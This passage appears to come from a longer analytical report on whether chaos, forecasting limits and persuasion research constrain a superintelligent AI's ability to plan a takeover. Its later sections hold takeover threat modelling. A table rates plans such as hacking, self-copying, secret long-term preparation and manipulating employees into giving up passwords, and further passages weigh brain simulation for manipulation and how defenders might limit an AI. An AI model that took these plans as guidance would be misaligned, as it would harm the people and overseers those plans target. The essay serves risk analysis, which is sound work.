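Weather is the chaotic system that people have tried hardest to predict. Meteorologists have long put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks, and they usually credit the figure to Edward Lorenz. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it instead to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model of the global atmosphere doubled every five days. Later work has moved the limit only modestly. A 2019 study cited in the paper found that reducing the errors in a forecast's starting conditions to a tenth of today's level would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Other simulations put the limit at 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

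The horizon formula would allow much more than this. If errors always doubled in five days, every tenfold improvement in measurement would add almost 17 days to the horizon. The gains seem to be smaller in the atmosphere because it contains motion on many scales, and errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms. Better measurement confines the remaining error to smaller scales, where it grows faster.

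Some invented numbers show why this could produce a fixed limit. Suppose an error takes four days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest ones, and each step further down in size takes two thirds as long as the step above it. The total time is 4 + 2.7 + 1.8 + ..., which never exceeds 12 days, however small the scale at which the error starts. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect. The three equations that Lorenz published in 1963 are chaotic, but they have no small scales from which errors could spread upwards. Popular accounts usually attribute the butterfly effect to these equations, which an article in Physics Today points out is not quite correct.

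AI weather models learn from about 40 years of records to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, then use each prediction as the starting point for the next. By many common measures they beat the best physics-based models with a tiny fraction of the computing power. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that this kind of forecasting would need 10³⁰ years of data. That estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day like today and predict that the same weather would follow. Neural networks use a far more efficient method, so the failure of one method should not be treated as a limit on all of them.

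Vonich and Hakim used one of these models, GraphCast, to look for a longer horizon. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere and compared it with the actual weather. They then adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times. The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set that they adjusted over a longer period, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept detectable skill for 33. Vonich and Hakim infer that large-scale weather is predictable for at least a month, and that small-scale errors may affect it only weakly.

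But Vonich and Hakim had to know the later weather to find the right starting states, and a forecaster doesn't know it. The adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's faults rather than corrected the record of the atmosphere. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another model, Pangu-Weather, the error in its four-day forecasts fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Some of the difference may be because Pangu-Weather could not use all the adjusted information. Part of the improvement probably did come from more accurate starting states, but it is hard to tell how much.

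Hassanzadeh and colleagues give another reason for caution: AI weather models usually lack the real butterfly effect. They tested why with a simplified system devised by Lorenz, which has 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network that learned only from the slow variables, at widely spaced times, had a Lyapunov exponent (the rate at which small errors grow) about one-eighth of the true system's. A network that learned from all the variables at every time step reproduced the true error growth, but its forecasts were about seven times worse. The official versions of Pangu-Weather show a similar trade-off. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time stays useful for 9.3 days. The one-hour version stays useful for only 2.0 days, but its errors grow more like those in a physics-based model.

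Their explanation is that the training data leave out small, fast motions. A network can learn the average effect of these motions on large-scale weather without reproducing the errors they cause. A model can therefore forecast very well and still be poor evidence of how fast errors grow in the real atmosphere. This weakens the case, based on GraphCast, for a forecasting limit of a month or more.

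Researchers disagree about whether AI weather models should reproduce the rapid early growth of tiny errors. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent models spread errors to larger scales correctly but reproduce this early growth poorly, and it recommends better physical constraints. Vonich and Hakim suggest that it may be correct to leave the growth out, and they can point to forecasts that matched the real weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues consider its absence an advantage for forecasting days ahead but a flaw in representing the physics.

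On the most optimistic reading, weather can be forecast about a month ahead, roughly double the traditional limit. That is still far too short for a plan that depends on the weather years from now. The experiments do suggest that a forecaster can sometimes do better by ignoring detail, which would help a planner that cares only about the large-scale result.

Planners can often use averages too. An umbrella company can predict roughly how many wet days London will have the year after next, even though nobody can predict which days those will be. Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns in them that people have missed. They add that in more complicated systems the statistics can also change unpredictably.

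### Avoiding the chaos or correcting it

Heninger concludes from his pinball calculation that if you cannot predict what will happen, you "cannot plan a strategy that allows you ...". He then describes how professional players catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still and aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. They keep the ball away from the disks, where its motion is chaotic, as much as they can.

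Readers of the essay objected that this undoes its conclusion. Experts can keep a ball in play for a very long time, so the limit of twelve bounces does not cap their scores. The limit is correct, but it applies to a part of the table they have learned to avoid. The objection seems right about pinball. Heninger could reply that players cannot always avoid the chaos, and he suspects that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring it back. An AI's opponents could also be unpredictable on purpose, like the defender in Weisiger's example who tosses a coin.

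A player with the right equipment could control the ball even while it bounced off the disks. After every bounce, the player would measure the ball's position and use a magnet under the table to return it to within one micrometre of its intended path. By the next bounce the error would grow to about five micrometres, and the player would correct it again. The error would never get much larger than that, however many times the ball bounced. Without corrections, the same one-micrometre error would ruin the forecast in about six bounces.

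If the observer corrects the ball less often, each correction has to be larger.

| Bounces between corrections | Error when the next correction comes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 micrometres |
| 2 | 25 micrometres |
| 4 | 0.6 mm |
| 6 | 1.6 cm |
| 7 | 7.8 cm, so the ball has probably missed a disk |

Speed, precision and force can therefore partly replace one another. An observer who can correct only every fourth bounce could still keep the error to five micrometres by measuring 125 times more precisely, or accept the larger error and use a stronger magnet.

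Heninger's pinball player has no magnet, and the rules forbid one. Critics replied that an AI with a real goal would have no reason to follow such rules. It could open the machine and change the score, or pay an expert to play for it. This objection is fair when applied to takeover, where an AI would choose its own methods, but it changes the question from how well the AI predicts to what it can access.

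### How to control a chaotic system

In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that very small adjustments can control a chaotic system. Such a system keeps coming close to regular, repeating motions that it would follow forever if nothing disturbed it. These motions are unstable, so it soon leaves them. The physicists' method is to choose one of these motions, wait until the system comes near it, and then make a slight adjustment at each step to keep the system there.

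A standard model of an insect population shows how this works. Each generation's size follows from the last by

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ (1 − xₙ)

where x is the population as a fraction of the largest possible one, and r is a growth rate that a keeper can change slightly by giving more or less food. At r = 3.9 the population rises and falls chaotically, with a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.5 per generation. A keeper who counts the insects to within 0.001 can forecast about 11 generations ahead.

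The population would stay constant at x = 1 − 1/3.9, or about 0.744, if it ever landed there exactly. But any small deviation becomes 1.9 times as large in the next generation and changes sign, so a population that is slightly too big becomes one that is more clearly too small. Raising r by a small amount *s* makes the next generation larger by about 0.19*s*. If the population is too large by *e*, the keeper can therefore raise r by 10*e*, and the two effects cancel:

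−1.9e + 0.19 × 10e = 0

Suppose the keeper never changes r by more than 0.05, or about 1.3%. The method then works only when the population is within 0.005 of the target, which may take a hundred generations or so to happen. After that, the keeper can hold the population there indefinitely, even with a counting error of 0.001, which would limit a forecast to 11 generations. The error causes a deviation of about 0.002 in the next generation, and the keeper corrects that before it grows.

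However, small adjustments can usually only select among the things a chaotic system already does. The keeper can hold the population at 0.744 because the system already has a balance point there. To create one at 0.9, the keeper would have to raise r to 10.

To control a chaotic system, the controller must also observe it and respond before the error grows too large. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) adds that the controller must be able to put in a signal of the same kind as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies. In fusion experiments, magnets can hold a turbulent plasma in place because sensors and computers adjust them many times before the plasma could escape. Weather is harder to control. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control it, for example by seeding clouds, but that they would have to adjust what they do every day.

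Some critics even argue that chaos makes a system easier to steer, since if one flap of a butterfly's wings can cause a hurricane, another could prevent one. A small push can indeed have a large effect. On Heninger's table, moving the ball by the width of an atom changes its position by 2.4 cm twelve bounces later. But the player has to know which way to push it. The effect of the push and the player's error about the ball's position grow at the same rate, so if the push is smaller than the error at the start, its effect will still be smaller twelve bounces later. Steering with one tiny push therefore requires foresight that chaos rules out, though many small corrections can work without it.

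Other people may also be trying to control the same system. If a second player has a magnet too and checks the ball twice as often, that player can cancel most of the first player's corrections without being any cleverer. An AI may well be the faster player, especially inside computer networks, but then its advantage comes more from speed and access than from foresight.

### Whether the argument proves too much

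Critics have also objected that the argument from chaos would rule out human planning too. In its crudest form, the argument is that plans require prediction, that chaotic systems are common and unpredictable, and that a superintelligence therefore cannot plan well enough to take over. Yet people found enough regularity in a partly chaotic world to build cities and go to the Moon, and a superintelligence might find more.

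This is a good reply to the crude version, but it is less effective against Heninger and Johnson. They claim only that some abilities have a low ceiling, and say that many tasks undoubtedly have ample room above human performance. Everything people have achieved is compatible with a limit on particular predictions, because none of it depended on those predictions.

The critics are right that the important question is how much useful regularity people have not yet found. Anyone who thinks little is left has to explain why science and technology keep advancing, and rule out every way around the chaotic parts of the world. But the critics can't show that much is left either. We can't use chaos theory to work out how much remains to be discovered about computer security or how governments make decisions.

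The two sides are closer than their exchange suggests. AI Impacts lists several reasons why its own argument may be weaker than it looks. Many important systems have so many variables that it is hard to prove they are chaotic. Engineers can sometimes remove the chaos, make it irrelevant, or choose which chaotic pattern a system follows. AI Impacts concludes that only some chaotic systems are truly unpredictable.

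### Chaos in the brain

AI Impacts also applies the argument to people. An AI might try to manipulate someone by simulating their brain, testing thousands of sentences on the simulation and using the one that worked best. AI Impacts argues that chaos would defeat this method, because wherever the brain behaves chaotically, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second.

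The evidence that brains are chaotic is mixed. *Chaos in Humans* describes one kind of guinea pig neuron in which uncertainty doubles every 5 to 10 milliseconds when the cells interact. The retina responds the same way to every flash of a light that flashes fewer than 9 times a second. Above 9 flashes a second, its response repeats every two flashes, above 12 it repeats every four, and above 15 it is chaotic. In rabbits, the neurons that process smell normally fire chaotically, but they settle into a regular rhythm when the rabbit smells an odor it has learned.

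Electrodes on the scalp record millions of neurons at once, and researchers disagree about whether the irregular signals from the whole brain are chaos or noise. A researcher quoted by RIKEN (2024), a Japanese research institute, says the question is still under debate. Epileptic seizures are an exception, because they are clearly chaotic, with uncertainty doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

Even if neurons fire chaotically, a person's behaviour may not be chaotic. The RIKEN researchers fed cues about an object's location into a model network with chaotic dynamics. Individual neurons fired irregularly, but over time the pattern of firing represented the probabilities of the different locations. Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* describes 3 to 12 days of recordings from electrodes inside the brains of twenty people as they socialised, used their devices and slept. Their brain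 networks formed stable states that predicted behaviour, while changes in behaviour came with bursts of chaotic activity. If that holds generally, an AI could predict quite well what someone will do while they remain in one state, but less well what they will do after it ends.

A manipulator needs to predict whether an employee will open an attachment or a minister will sign an order, and rarely needs to know the exact activity of their neurons. An AI with a good simulation of the person could run it a thousand times for each message it was considering, with slightly different starting states. If one message worked in 700 runs and another in 400, it would choose the first. It would not know whether that message would work on the real person, but its odds would be better than without the simulation.

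AI Impacts accepts that this kind of statistical prediction might be possible, but warns that the probabilities could also change chaotically. Its claim that simulation cannot work therefore holds only for a manipulator who needs one exact response or a long series of them.

A stronger objection to brain simulation is practical. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but AI Impacts reported in 2023 that nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the worm. A human brain has tens of billions of neurons, and the manipulator would first have to find a way to scan it.

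An AI could avoid all this by relying on rules of thumb about people. AI Impacts suggests these might be the best predictors available, just as historical averages beat detailed weather models at long range. It takes this as a reason to think people are harder to manipulate than some writers fear. But human manipulators have only ever had rules of thumb, and some of them do very well. An AI could learn from far more conversations than any person has. Experiments on persuasion, unlike neuroscience, can show how much this helps.

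A manipulator in conversation also gets feedback, so it can see that an argument has annoyed someone and try another. If chaos weakens its influence over time, it needs to stay in contact, and anyone who can cut off that contact has a defence.

### Which takeover plans the argument defeats

The argument from chaos is most effective against a story that AI Impacts says people tell about superintelligence. In the story, an AI locked in a box says something to its keeper that slightly changes the keeper's tone of voice in the next conversation. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with factories that build tiny lethal machines. Because the AI could not observe or influence events after its first remark, it would have to predict many conversations and accidents in advance. A small error in one prediction could make all the later ones wrong, so no amount of intelligence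 would make the plan reliable.

Other plans depend much less on distant details.

| Plan | What the AI has to foresee | Does chaos defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Start a long chain of events with one remark | Every link, before the first one happens | Yes |
| Control one person through an exact simulation of their brain | Their precise responses over a long period | Yes, wherever those responses depend on chaotic activity |
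| Persuade many people and keep the ones who agree | Which messages tend to work | No |
| Break into computers, earn money and copy itself | The result of the next attempt | No |
| Prepare in secret for years against alert opponents | What people will notice and how they will react | Only if the AI cannot safely observe and correct |

Computers are especially favourable for an AI to work in. *Chaos in Humans* points out that engineers design them so that microscopic disturbances do not change a bit from 0 to 1. A program therefore gives the same result each time it runs from the same state, and a stolen file is still an exact copy a year later. Factories and power stations also work because engineers have removed most of their unpredictability. An AI that relied mainly on machines would face less chaos than one that relied on politicians' moods.

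Barak and Edelman's doubts about long-range strategy are most relevant to the last row of the table. An AI that prepares in secret can correct its course, but each correction is an action that someone might notice. If it corrects too rarely, its errors grow, as they do in pinball. We can't tell from chaos theory which danger is greater, because that depends on how closely people are watching.

The requirements for control also suggest that defenders should keep an AI from seeing the results of its actions, or impose long delays on its actions in the outside world. The AI would then have to rely on prediction, and the horizon formula limits how far ahead it can predict. A one-day delay would do little to stop a plan that unfolds slowly, but it could ruin one that depends on a fast-moving negotiation. Any unsupervised network connection would restore both the AI's observations and its speed.

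## How well people and political events can be forecast and influenced

Researchers have to measure how far ahead anyone can foresee an election or a coup, because they can't work it out from chaos theory. Since the 1980s, they have done this by collecting forecasts and later checking how many came true.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance isn't necessarily wrong if it fails to happen. Researchers therefore judge forecasters over many questions, often by the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

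B = (p − o)² + ((1 − p) − (1 − o))² = 2(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to "yes", and o is 1 if the answer turned out to be yes and 0 if it was no. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 2, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5. (Many researchers leave out the factor of 2, which halves every score.)

| Question | Answer | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster |
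|---|---|---|---|
| Will the government fall by June? | No | 20%, scores 0.08 | 5%, scores 0.005 |
| Will the president win re-election? | Yes | 70%, scores 0.18 | 95%, scores 0.005 |
| Will the ceasefire last until December? | No | 40%, scores 0.32 | 90%, scores 1.62 |
| Average | | 0.19 | 0.54 |

The bold forecaster is almost exactly right twice and still scores worse than someone who says 50% every time, because squaring the error gives one confident mistake a large penalty.

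If an event has probability q, a forecaster gets the best average score by forecasting q, and that score is 2q(1 − q), or 0.42 for an event with a 30% chance. This is the "irreducible error" that Narayanan and Kapoor believe trained people have nearly reached at political forecasting. Because nobody can observe q, a score alone can't show how much forecasters could still improve.

### How far ahead people can see

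In the 1980s, Tetlock began to collect predictions from 284 experts who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He had about 28,000 predictions by the time he published *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. On average, the experts did only slightly better than someone who gives every possible answer the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended past trends. The experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they predicted about five years ahead.

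The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein took this as evidence that long-term political forecasting is impossible. In a passage that Sotala quotes, they argue that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can say how.

People did much better in Tetlock's next study, the Good Judgment Project, which asked about shorter periods. It began in 2011 as an entry in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Most questions, such as whether North Korea would launch a new multistage missile before May 2014, closed within a year. Tetlock and his colleagues called the best performers superforecasters. According to Sotala, superforecasters averaged a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.25 after the first year, against 0.37 for the other participants, and teams beat individuals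 with similar training by 0.05 to 0.10.

The superforecasters could also forecast further ahead. Sotala reports that they were more accurate at 300 days than the other forecasters were at 100. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) cites a 2015 paper by Barbara Mellers and colleagues that found a larger gap, 300 days to 60, apparently for the narrower skill of telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't. So skill can extend the range of a political forecast several times over, at least within a year.

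The evidence for longer periods is thinner. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of the questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups equally accurate overall. Both groups were sometimes badly wrong. For example, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and this happened in July 2025.

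Tetlock and three colleagues published a test of much longer-range forecasts in 2023. In 1988 and 1997, experts had predicted which countries would get nuclear weapons and which borders would move, both of which change slowly, over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat non-specialists at predicting nuclear proliferation but not border changes. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where expertise gave no advantage in short-range forecasts.

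Kahneman and Klein's verdict was therefore too sweeping. But Tetlock and his colleagues deliberately chose favourable questions. Few countries acquire nuclear weapons in any 25-year period, so a forecaster who always predicts no change will usually be right. A takeover plan would depend more on things that change quickly, such as who runs a ministry and whether that person trusts AI.

### Predicting lives and hit songs

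In the Fragile Families Challenge, Salganik and colleagues (2020) tested how well researchers could predict individual people's lives. They gave 160 teams data from a study that had followed 4,242 American families since the birth of a child. The data included 12,942 variables covering the child's first nine years, along with six outcomes at age fifteen for half of the families. The teams then predicted those outcomes for the other half, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job.

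The organisers measured success by

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors from always guessing the average)

so that 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 means perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only 11%, and one of 0.05 by less than 3%. A regression with four variables, three of them about the mother when the child was born, did almost as well.

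The teams used many different methods but made similar predictions. The two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. This suggests that a cleverer analyst would not have predicted much more accurately from the same data. The result is weaker evidence about what an analyst could do with better data, such as the families' messages and bank records, or with data on far more than about 2,000 families. In a 2024 follow-up, several of the same researchers interviewed 40 of the families and concluded that some errors came from events after the last survey and others from circumstances the surveys had not recorded.

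Weak predictions can still be useful to someone who can choose among many people. An R² of 0.05 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22 between prediction and outcome. If a manipulator could predict gullibility that well and approached only the 1% of people who looked most gullible, those people would be, on average, 0.6 standard deviations more gullible than the population. The manipulator would misjudge many of them but still do better than by choosing people at random.

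In the Music Lab experiments (2006), Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts studied a different obstacle, people's tendency to copy one another. On their website, 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

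All eight worlds started with the same songs, no downloads and the same kind of visitors, but different songs became hits in each. The song "Lockdown" came 26th among visitors who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but the others could finish almost anywhere in the rankings. When the site listed the songs in order of popularity, visitors copied one another more, and success became more unequal and less predictable.

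The researchers ran the same situation eight times, so experiments like this can show something about unpredictability that forecasting tournaments can't. A forecaster who knew the songs and the average visitor's taste perfectly still couldn't have predicted which middling song would win. Someone who also knew the visitors' individual tastes and order of arrival might have done better, but the experiment didn't test this. Anyone could have made a good forecast once a song had a clear lead.

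In a 2008 follow-up with 12,207 new participants, Salganik and Watts reversed the true popularity rankings, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, though the very best ones eventually recovered. People also downloaded less music overall. An agent that controls what people see can therefore push an unpredictable market in a chosen direction without forecasting it.

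### AI forecasters against the best humans

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) describes the main benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The benchmark has two kinds of question. Software generates "dataset" questions from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and they more often need judgement about one-off events than dataset questions do.

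The best system, from the company Cassi AI, divides each question into smaller ones, searches for news, and combines the forecasts of several language models. Its accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. If the two were equally good, chance would produce at least as large a gap in the superforecasters' favour 41% of the time (p = 0.41). On market questions, Cassi ranks slightly above the superforecasters' median forecast. On dataset questions, 17 systems rank above it in preliminary results.

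The human side of this comparison is weak. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute must estimate how they would have done on the questions that AI systems answer now, and it says this estimate becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and updated little, although teamwork and frequent updates are a large part of their method. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions. But the objection is sound, since Tetlock's project found that teams do better.

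Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Dominus (2026) checked 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that, after correcting for the number of tests, none had beaten the market price they were given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. If that is right, the best humans and the best AI have matched each other, but neither has clearly improved on the public market price.

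The forecasting website Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which ten of its professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the best bots. Its scoring rule, for a yes-or-no question, is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the true answer divided by the professionals'. A score of −20 means that where the professionals said 70%, the bots said about 57%. According to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the ten best bots as a team have scored as follows:

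| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either side could have a true lead of about 6 points. The professionals still took the top four individual places. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding more bots does not help if most of them are worse.

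On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours on it and beat four startups that had raised a total of over $15 million. But the cup is open to anyone, so its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, calls such victories "more like exhibition results". A year earlier the forecaster had written that language models could not compete with the best people on political questions, but he now thinks they are close.

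| Test | Time range | AI against the humans |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, dataset questions | Mostly weeks or months so far | 17 systems ahead in preliminary results |
| ForecastBench, market questions | Mostly weeks or months so far | Cassi slightly ahead, within the margin of error |
| FutureEval, summer 2026 | Months | Bots slightly behind, within the margin of error |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Up to four months | First, second and fifth, in an open field |
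| Political forecasts over several years | Years | No results yet |

The last row matters most for long plans. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest time ranges. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, believes people still forecast better over periods of years, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this.

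Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at geopolitical forecasting. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, says that events are already proving them wrong, citing an earlier projection that AI would match superforecasters by mid-2027. AI seems to have matched them about a year early, but that does not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was that AI would not do meaningfully better than humans. FutureEval is the closest test of the prediction because its bots compete against a team of professionals, who are still ahead by a fraction of a point.

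If a good team with simple tools already extracts nearly all the information in the data, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, AI scores should catch up with the best human scores and then level off. If people still miss much of that information, AI scores should keep rising beyond that level. Two seasons of near-ties are not enough to distinguish these possibilities. The comparison is also becoming harder to interpret because many top human forecasters now use AI that can do a week's research in half an hour, so their scores no longer measure what people can do with simple tools.

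### Persuading people

Trained humans are not very persuasive in politics, so an AI could outperform them without being very persuasive itself. In a 2018 review of 49 field experiments, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman estimated that campaign visits, calls and advertisements have, on average, no effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections. Voters have usually heard the arguments already and know which party they support.

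Conversations with AI have had larger effects on what people say they believe. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, people who discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4 became about 20% less confident in it, and the effect lasted at least two months. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 study of online debates by Francesco Salvi and colleagues. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates that were not tied. The human debaters were ordinary volunteers, so the study could not test claims about trained debaters.

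Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published a persuasion experiment with nearly 77,000 people and 19 language models in 2025. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The most persuasive models made more factual claims, and a larger share of them were false. Tailoring messages to the individual mattered much less than training or instructions, so an AI may not need a detailed model of a person's mind to persuade them.

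Hackenburg and colleagues then compared AI with experts in a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This is strong evidence that trained people are not close to the limit of persuasion.

But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers only persuasion against people's own self-interest. Their objection to tests based on small charitable gifts also applies to the canvassing result, though less strongly now that the comparison is with professionals. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also points to people who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and to a man whose chatbot may have encouraged him to try to kill Queen Elizabeth II. These cases show that conversations with AI can be involved in extreme acts, but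 not how often this happens or whether a skilled human manipulator would have had more influence on the same people. The prediction as stated is still untested, but the reasoning behind it looks weaker than it did in 2025.

A threefold advantage could matter a lot or very little in a takeover, depending on how people react to failed attempts. Suppose that out of every 1,000 employees, one would give a password to a human con artist, three would give one to an AI, and ten would report the attempt.

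| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success within 1,000 attempts, if nobody reports them | 63% | 95% |
| Chance of success before the first report | 9% | 23% |

If reports lead to no action, both will probably get the password, and the AI's skill mainly saves time. If the first report alerts the whole company, the AI still fails more than three times out of four. These rates are invented, and no published experiment has measured them for serious crimes.

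### Room above the best humans

Sotala (2017) argues that people are far from the limits of prediction, partly because human experts can keep only about three causal factors and six steps in mind when they imagine how a situation will develop. An AI could work with many more, follow several lines of research at once, and combine them by explicit rules that it can correct when a forecast fails. A subject that human experts can't predict may therefore be predictable for an AI. Sotala compares this with weather forecasting, which was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories and instruments.

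He has been right about the method. The best systems do split questions into parts and research them in parallel, and they read sources that few people would bother with. Preseen's system worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. AI developers have also found a partial remedy for the lack of feedback that Sotala considers the main reason why political experts learn so little. They can give a system only the information that was available before some past event, let it make a forecast, correct the method and try again. No human can forget the outcome and start over. (A language model may remember it from training, though, which makes such tests easy to get wrong.)

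Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, disagrees about how much this can achieve. Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy writing for the national security site Lawfare, argues that the political future is contingent, meaning that the same present can lead to several futures. People also respond to forecasts and to each other's moves. Carrying an umbrella won't stop the rain, but a government that expects an invasion can move its troops to deter the invader. For this reason, he expects political forecasts to remain less accurate than weather forecasts.

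Brenner adds that data can be missing, secret or false, and that the past can be a poor guide. Before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States sent no spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like it. Brenner thinks that a system trained on historical data would tend to make the same mistake.

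Sotala and Brenner are both partly right. If the future is contingent, the best possible forecast is a probability between 0 and 1, but one forecaster's probabilities can still be much better than another's. Brenner goes too far in calling such a future "not amenable to probabilistic quantification", since superforecasters have quantified it with some success for over a decade. He is more convincing about surprises, because forecasting tournaments consist mostly of questions that somebody thought to ask, and people can dismiss events that later happen. In 1941, for example, senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because it seemed too improbable.

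The tournament results don't yet support Sotala's stronger hope that modest improvements in simulation would bring drastic gains. AI forecasters can already read and calculate far more than any person, but so far they have only matched the best human forecasters at ranges of a few months. Either much of the remaining error is irreducible, or current systems make poor use of what they read. *Tetlock Among the Machines* leans towards the second explanation, because the systems still cannot open some web pages, and they sometimes misuse probabilities and miss connections that people notice.

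### Short forecasts and long plans

A long plan doesn't always require long-range forecasts. Suppose two parties compete for power and have a 3% chance of swapping places each month. The chance that the party now in power will be in power *n* months from now is (1 + 0.94^*n*)/2.

| Time between the decision and its result | Chance that today's governing party is in power then |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 97% |
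| 6 months | 84% |
| 1 year | 74% |
| 3 years | 55% |

How far ahead an agent must forecast politics depends on its slowest irreversible commitment much more than on the length of its whole plan. An agent that can win a party's favour within a month only needs to know who will govern next month, and it can repeat this for decades while almost always backing the right side. If it has to start building a factory three years before it needs the government's protection, it must forecast politics three years ahead, which it can do hardly better than chance.

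Making new forecasts also helps after a surprise. Sotala cites Tetlock's argument that even if nobody could have foreseen the attacks of 11 September 2001, good forecasters could have predicted many of their consequences, such as whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden. Most politicians work largely by reacting to events they didn't foresee, and an agent that forecast the consequences well could do this sooner and better than its rivals.

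However, a planner needs to know what will happen if it does one thing rather than another, and forecasting tournaments seldom test that. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of an election. A bad economy may be more likely in the year after a Democratic win, but perhaps only because the economy was already bad and helped the Democrats win. A forecaster could get the probabilities right and still be wrong about how electing the Democrats would affect the economy.

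About a year before that post, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought AI systems had probably improved since then but were still behind the best superforecasters. To test causal forecasts, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes. An AI that became good at causal forecasts in such games would still have to find out whether the skill carried over to politics.

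The plan would also depend on how fast rival AI systems improve, which forecasters have been unusually bad at predicting. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. The same post counts this among their failures. An AI that relied on similar methods could prepare for much weaker rivals than it would face, unless it had better information about them than public forecasters have.

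## How far better thinking shortens work that depends on experiments

Even an agent that could forecast every election would have to wait for a cell culture to grow. How much that wait matters depends partly on how much of the project's time it takes up.

### Amdahl's law

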